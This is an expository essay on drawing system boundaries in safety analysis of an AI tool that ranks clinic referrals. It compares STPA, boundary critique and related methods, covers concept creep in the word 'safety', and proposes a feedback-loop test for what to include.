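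**Several lines in turn.** Williams and Yampolskiy think that drawing the line "requires some intuition", so they recommend repeating parts of the analysis with different lines. They also tell analysts to consider several targets, meaning things that the AI's output affects. In a chemical plant, the target could be a signal inside the computer, a valve, the flow through the valve or the reaction downstream. For each target, analysts rate how quickly the AI affects it and how well people could notice and correct a mistake. For the clinic, the ratings might look like this:

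| Target | Time before the AI affects it | Can staff observe it? | How often does someone look? | Can they correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's place on the list | Seconds | Yes, on the booking screen | All day | Easily |
| The appointment date | Days | Yes | When the patient rings | Usually |
| The patient's health | Weeks or months | Not before the appointment | Rarely | Sometimes too late |
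| The wording of referral letters | Months | Only by comparing many letters | Never | Slowly |

An analyst who considered only the first target would conclude that the clinic can supervise its AI without difficulty.

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, developed boundary critique in the 1980s to examine who draws the boundaries in public planning and who is left out. His twelve questions cover who benefits from a plan, who decides, whose expertise counts, and who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. Planners answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. At the clinic, answering these questions might show that managers measure success by the average wait of patients who attended, which excludes anyone who died before being seen. It might also draw attention to people who never get a letter because they have no family doctor.

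### Where the rules disagree

| Part of the clinic's world | Leveson | Hollnagel and Woods | Williams and Yampolskiy | Ulrich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and referral form | Inside | Inside | Inside every time | Who decided what counts as urgent? |
| Cancelled appointments and evening sessions | Outside, if the supplier does the analysis | Inside | Inside at least once | Who gets them? |
| Number of funded appointments | Outside | Outside | Inside at least once | Who decides, and can patients object? |
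| Wording of letters | Partly inside, through the form | Outside, unless the clinic can influence it | A separate target | What do family doctors know that the designers don't? |
| People without a referral | Outside | Outside | Inside only if somebody thinks of them | Who speaks for them? |

The disagreement in the second row is about whose control counts. Leveson and Thomas sometimes mention operators as well as designers, so the disagreement mostly disappears if the hospital and its supplier do the analysis together.

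The third row is harder. Funding matters a great deal, but nobody doing the analysis controls it, so Leveson's rule and Hollnagel and Woods's rule both place it in the environment. That makes sense for engineers, who need something they can change, but it also lets a hospital treat the shortage of appointments as fixed and declare the ranking safe. Hollnagel and Woods recognise the risk of leaving things out, and warn that people who disregard the couplings between systems do so at their peril (quoted in *Cognitive systems*, Bade's 2008 review of their books).

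Ulrich's questions are the best protection against a convenient boundary, but they come with no rule for when to stop asking. Repeating the analysis with a different boundary can reveal that the conclusion depends on that choice. However, each repetition takes longer, and the comparison doesn't establish which boundary was right.

In a real hospital, even the parts would be hard to separate. *Context and Complexity in Telemedicine Evaluation* describes a study of teams performing ERCP, an examination of the bile and pancreatic ducts. The researchers struggled to set clear boundaries because clinical and administrative tasks were mixed in ways that job titles didn't reflect. A clerk who hears that a patient on the phone is breathless, and tells a specialist, is helping to judge urgency.

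The right boundary can also change. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) compares setting an AI agent's boundary to analysing a four-rotor drone, whose motion engineers can split into separate parts only under certain conditions. At 100 letters a week, an analyst can study the ranking without the supply of appointments, but at 120 the analyst needs to study the two together. Judge and Elahi, in *Beyond the boundaries*, give the real case of Britain's electricity grid, which had gradually added many small generators. In August 2019, lightning caused a power cut that affected more than a million users and disrupted railways and hospitals. Reviews afterwards found that some of the grid's software and working practices might still have suited the older, more centralised system.

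### The case against wide boundaries

The most obvious objection to a very wide boundary is that nobody would finish the analysis. In STPA, analysts check each control action for four kinds of error. Three controllers with five actions each would need 60 checks, and 30 such controllers would need 600, before the analysts considered how the controllers affect one another. Even a complete model might not help much. According to *Striving for safety*, an accurate model of a whole organisation and its technology would be so complex that its behaviour would be as surprising as that of the real system.

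Leveson and Thomas use abstraction to keep wide boundaries manageable. They start with a single "flight crew" instead of two or three pilots, and add detail only where it is needed. However, this can hide differences within a group. If the clinic's analysts draw all family doctors as one box, they may miss the single practice that exaggerates in every letter.

A second objection is that different analysts get different results. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly have found different hazards from those in their own study, and they value the methods for making analysts' judgements open to inspection. *Work with technology* calls the decision about how much to include "entirely pragmatic". That is fine for research, but a regulator may reasonably worry if a system's safety depends on who analysed it.

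The disagreement can help estimate how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards at the clinic, another finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total is about 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. Real teams tend to find the same easy hazards, which makes this estimate too low, but a team working alone couldn't make one.

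A wide boundary can also spread responsibility until nobody holds it. If a patient dies on the waiting list, the supplier can blame the wording of the letters, the doctors can blame the form, and the hospital can blame the health authority. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2017), in *A General Theory of Love*, doubted that traditional boundaries were enough for machines that change their behaviour after leaving the developer. Peter Ladkin, another contributor, had defended them partly because nobody can write a contract for part of a critical system unless the supplier's responsibilities are clear.

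The fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in 2017, shows that this worry is serious. Judge and Elahi describe a fragmented industry with too little accountability, and gaps between regulators that left room for shortcuts. But each body had its own narrow area, and the danger lay partly in the gaps between them. A wider analysis might have found those gaps, but it would also have needed to name someone to close each one. Rismani and colleagues consider it a strength of STPA that analysts can trace each harm back to the people who could reduce it. At the clinic, many people may affect how long a patient waits, but one named person should be responsible for checking on patients who have waited more than a month.

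### When "safety" covers every harm

The last objection concerns the word "safety". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) applies an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to widen over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. Its meaning spread horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and vertically to milder ones, such as a single unintended act.

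Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, where safety usually means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word's meaning has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to anxiety and low mood. In the clinic, the engineering definition would cover a patient's heart attack while on the waiting list. The wider definition could also cover the stress of waiting, a queue order that disadvantages some ethnic groups, and falling trust in hospitals.

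They think a wider definition encourages people to look for harms that older methods missed and makes authors of safety cases specify which harms they mean. They also describe the costs. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the governments' declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to putting America's workplace safety regulator in charge of discrimination as well. Blurring safety with other qualities also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as a safety advance.

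Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether broadening the meaning of "safety" is good overall. They warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept useless in practice, and that a very narrow definition would miss real harm. They compare a selection of papers and official documents with the engineering definition. This shows that many people in AI use the word more broadly than engineers do. It is weaker evidence that the meaning has changed over time because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the difference is partly between two fields.

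This is mainly an argument against a long list of losses, and analysts choose the losses separately from the boundary. The clinic's analysts can include family doctors inside the boundary and still count only serious illness as a loss.

Still, system-level methods encourage analysts to list more losses. Rismani and colleagues, for example, treat all potential harms from AI as valid. But analysts can rank the losses, so the clinic could put deaths first and leave stress to another team.

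### Why test the model by itself?

A good argument for the narrowest boundary is that a model with a dangerous ability has it in every deployment. Suppose a general-purpose model can break into hospital networks. One company may use it to rank patients and another to answer their questions, and a criminal may use it to attack both companies. The developer can test for this ability once, before anyone else has the model, whereas few clinics could run such a test. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can run it, so there is no single organisation for a wider analysis to include.

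The usual reply is that harm still depends on access and defences. Suppose each attempt by this model succeeds half the time against a network with old software and 1 per cent of the time against an updated one. If the attempts are independent, the model will almost certainly break into the first network within ten attempts, but it has only about a 10 per cent chance of breaking into the second. The model is the same in both cases, so a hospital could not work out its risk from a score for the model alone.

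Both arguments are right, and they suggest a division of work. If thorough tests find that a model can't do something dangerous, every customer gets some reassurance, at least until someone gives the model better tools or more training. If the tests find that it can, each customer needs to examine the access it gives the model and its own defences. Carlucci and colleagues also see system-level methods as complementing model tests. In Williams and Yampolskiy's method, analysts estimate the worst damage an AI could do by imagining a hostile person in control of it, and testing the model's abilities would make that estimate less of a guess.

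Model tests can also measure part of a feedback loop. The clinic's supplier could measure how strongly the wording of letters affects the ranking by adding "rapidly getting worse" to 1,000 old letters and recording how far the patients move up the list. It would still have to study family doctors to learn how strongly the ranking influences their wording.

### Do system-level methods find more hazards?

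There is some evidence, but much of it comes from people who developed or teach the methods. According to the *STPA Primer*, researchers have scientifically evaluated few of the traditional techniques, most of which are more than 50 years old, but have made many experimental comparisons with STPA. In an early comparison, Leveson (2003) found STPA "more comprehensive and complete" than a fault tree analysis. However, Leveson invented STPA, and completeness is partly a matter of judgement.

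A better study design uses a system that has had an accident and doesn't tell the analysts about it. Leveson has described such a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body. Teams applied several methods to part of a nuclear plant, and only the STPA team identified how an accident had already happened there. This is stronger evidence than a longer list of hazards, but it comes from one accident at one plant.

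Independent results are more mixed. In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply STPA and two traditional methods to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took these beginners longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues later compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, which considers how each component could fail, on a system that helps cars avoid collisions. The two methods gave similar results.

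Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, none of them general-purpose, including a Dutch hospital's tool for predicting sepsis in premature babies. They found that STPA needed only a few adaptations. But they were testing whether STPA could work for AI, and they did not run a rival method on the same systems. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and similar methods by argument, without trying them.

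Counting hazards is also a poor way to compare methods, because an analyst can list "a patient waits too long" as one hazard or split it into ten by department. If the same person uses both methods, the second benefits from what the first revealed. A longer list is useful only if somebody acts on it, and these comparisons didn't measure whether anyone was safer afterwards. The results give analysts a reason to try a system-level method when they suspect that the danger comes from interactions, but not to drop component-level methods, which may find a broken part faster.

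### A practical test for drawing the line

A workable rule is to widen the boundary whenever a feedback loop that could cause the loss crosses it. The analysis then makes assumptions about whatever stays outside, and somebody monitors whether they hold.

To apply the rule, analysts trace who or what changes in response to each of the machine's outputs, and whether that change affects what the machine later receives or does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of environment. The proximate environment is what a system is meant to act on, such as the room that a thermostat heats. The wider environment, such as the weather, can influence the system but isn't what it is meant to change. Analysts rarely forget the proximate environment, but they are more likely to miss a loop through the wider one because nobody intended the machine to affect it.

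The clinic's software unintentionally changes how family doctors write the letters it ranks. Suppose 50 letters a month would exaggerate anyway, and each exaggerated letter delays other patients enough to prompt, on average, 0.6 more the next month. The number settles at 50 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 125 a month. If each prompts 1.2 more, the number grows until nearly every letter exaggerates and the ranking is worthless. In either case, a patient with an honest letter could die waiting, so the doctors belong inside the boundary even though the clinic can't give them orders. In practice, specialists could record how urgent each case turned out to be, and the clinic could send every doctor a comparison with the letters.

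Whether funding belongs inside the boundary depends on how the health authority sets it. If the authority has fixed the number of appointments for three years, funding affects the clinic but the clinic doesn't affect funding, so funding can stay outside. If the authority uses the clinic's waiting times to set the budget, the analysts should include the authority, because there is a feedback loop. A ranking that improves the average wait while neglecting patients at the bottom of the list could lead the authority to cut appointments, which would make the neglect worse.

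The clinic can list what remains outside in a short table:

| Assumption | How the clinic checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 100 letters arrive a week, on average | A clerk counts them every Monday | The clinic manager adds evening sessions, and a doctor rings the patients at the bottom of the list |
| The authority keeps funding 100 appointments a week | The finance office reports any change | The medical director reviews whether the ranking is still safe |
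| The supplier hasn't changed the model | Staff check the version number each day | Staff rank a set of old letters again and compare the results |
| The hospital's network is working | An alarm sounds after ten minutes without a connection | Clerks book from that morning's printed list |

Some of these assumptions are worth testing by making them false on purpose. In the exchange with Chambers, Ladkin mentioned organisations that had claimed not to depend on GPS, but whose equipment stopped working when somebody jammed GPS nearby. The clinic could disconnect the ranking software for a morning and see what else stops working.

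Analysts can't include a feedback loop they don't know about, but somebody else may know about it. Judge and Elahi use the term "unknown knowns" for facts that some people in or around a system know and the decision-makers don't. In Britain, courts convicted sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, on unreliable computer data, although people inside the organisations involved had known of serious doubts about it. Receptionists in family doctors' offices may be the first to learn which phrase gets a patient seen at the clinic. Ulrich's question about who has been left out is therefore also a practical way to find loops.

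People who never get a referral may have no effect on the ranking, so no loop runs through them and the loop test leaves them out, but the clinic's choices can still harm them. Analysts should decide whether to count that harm as a loss before they draw any boundary.

Given enough time, almost everything an AI affects might affect it in return. The clinic can limit its search to feedback loops that could cause the loss before the next review. If it reviews the system every year, it can leave out the possibility that medical schools will eventually teach students to write for the software. But if the number of exaggerated letters doubles within a month, a yearly review is too slow, and the clinic should review the system sooner.
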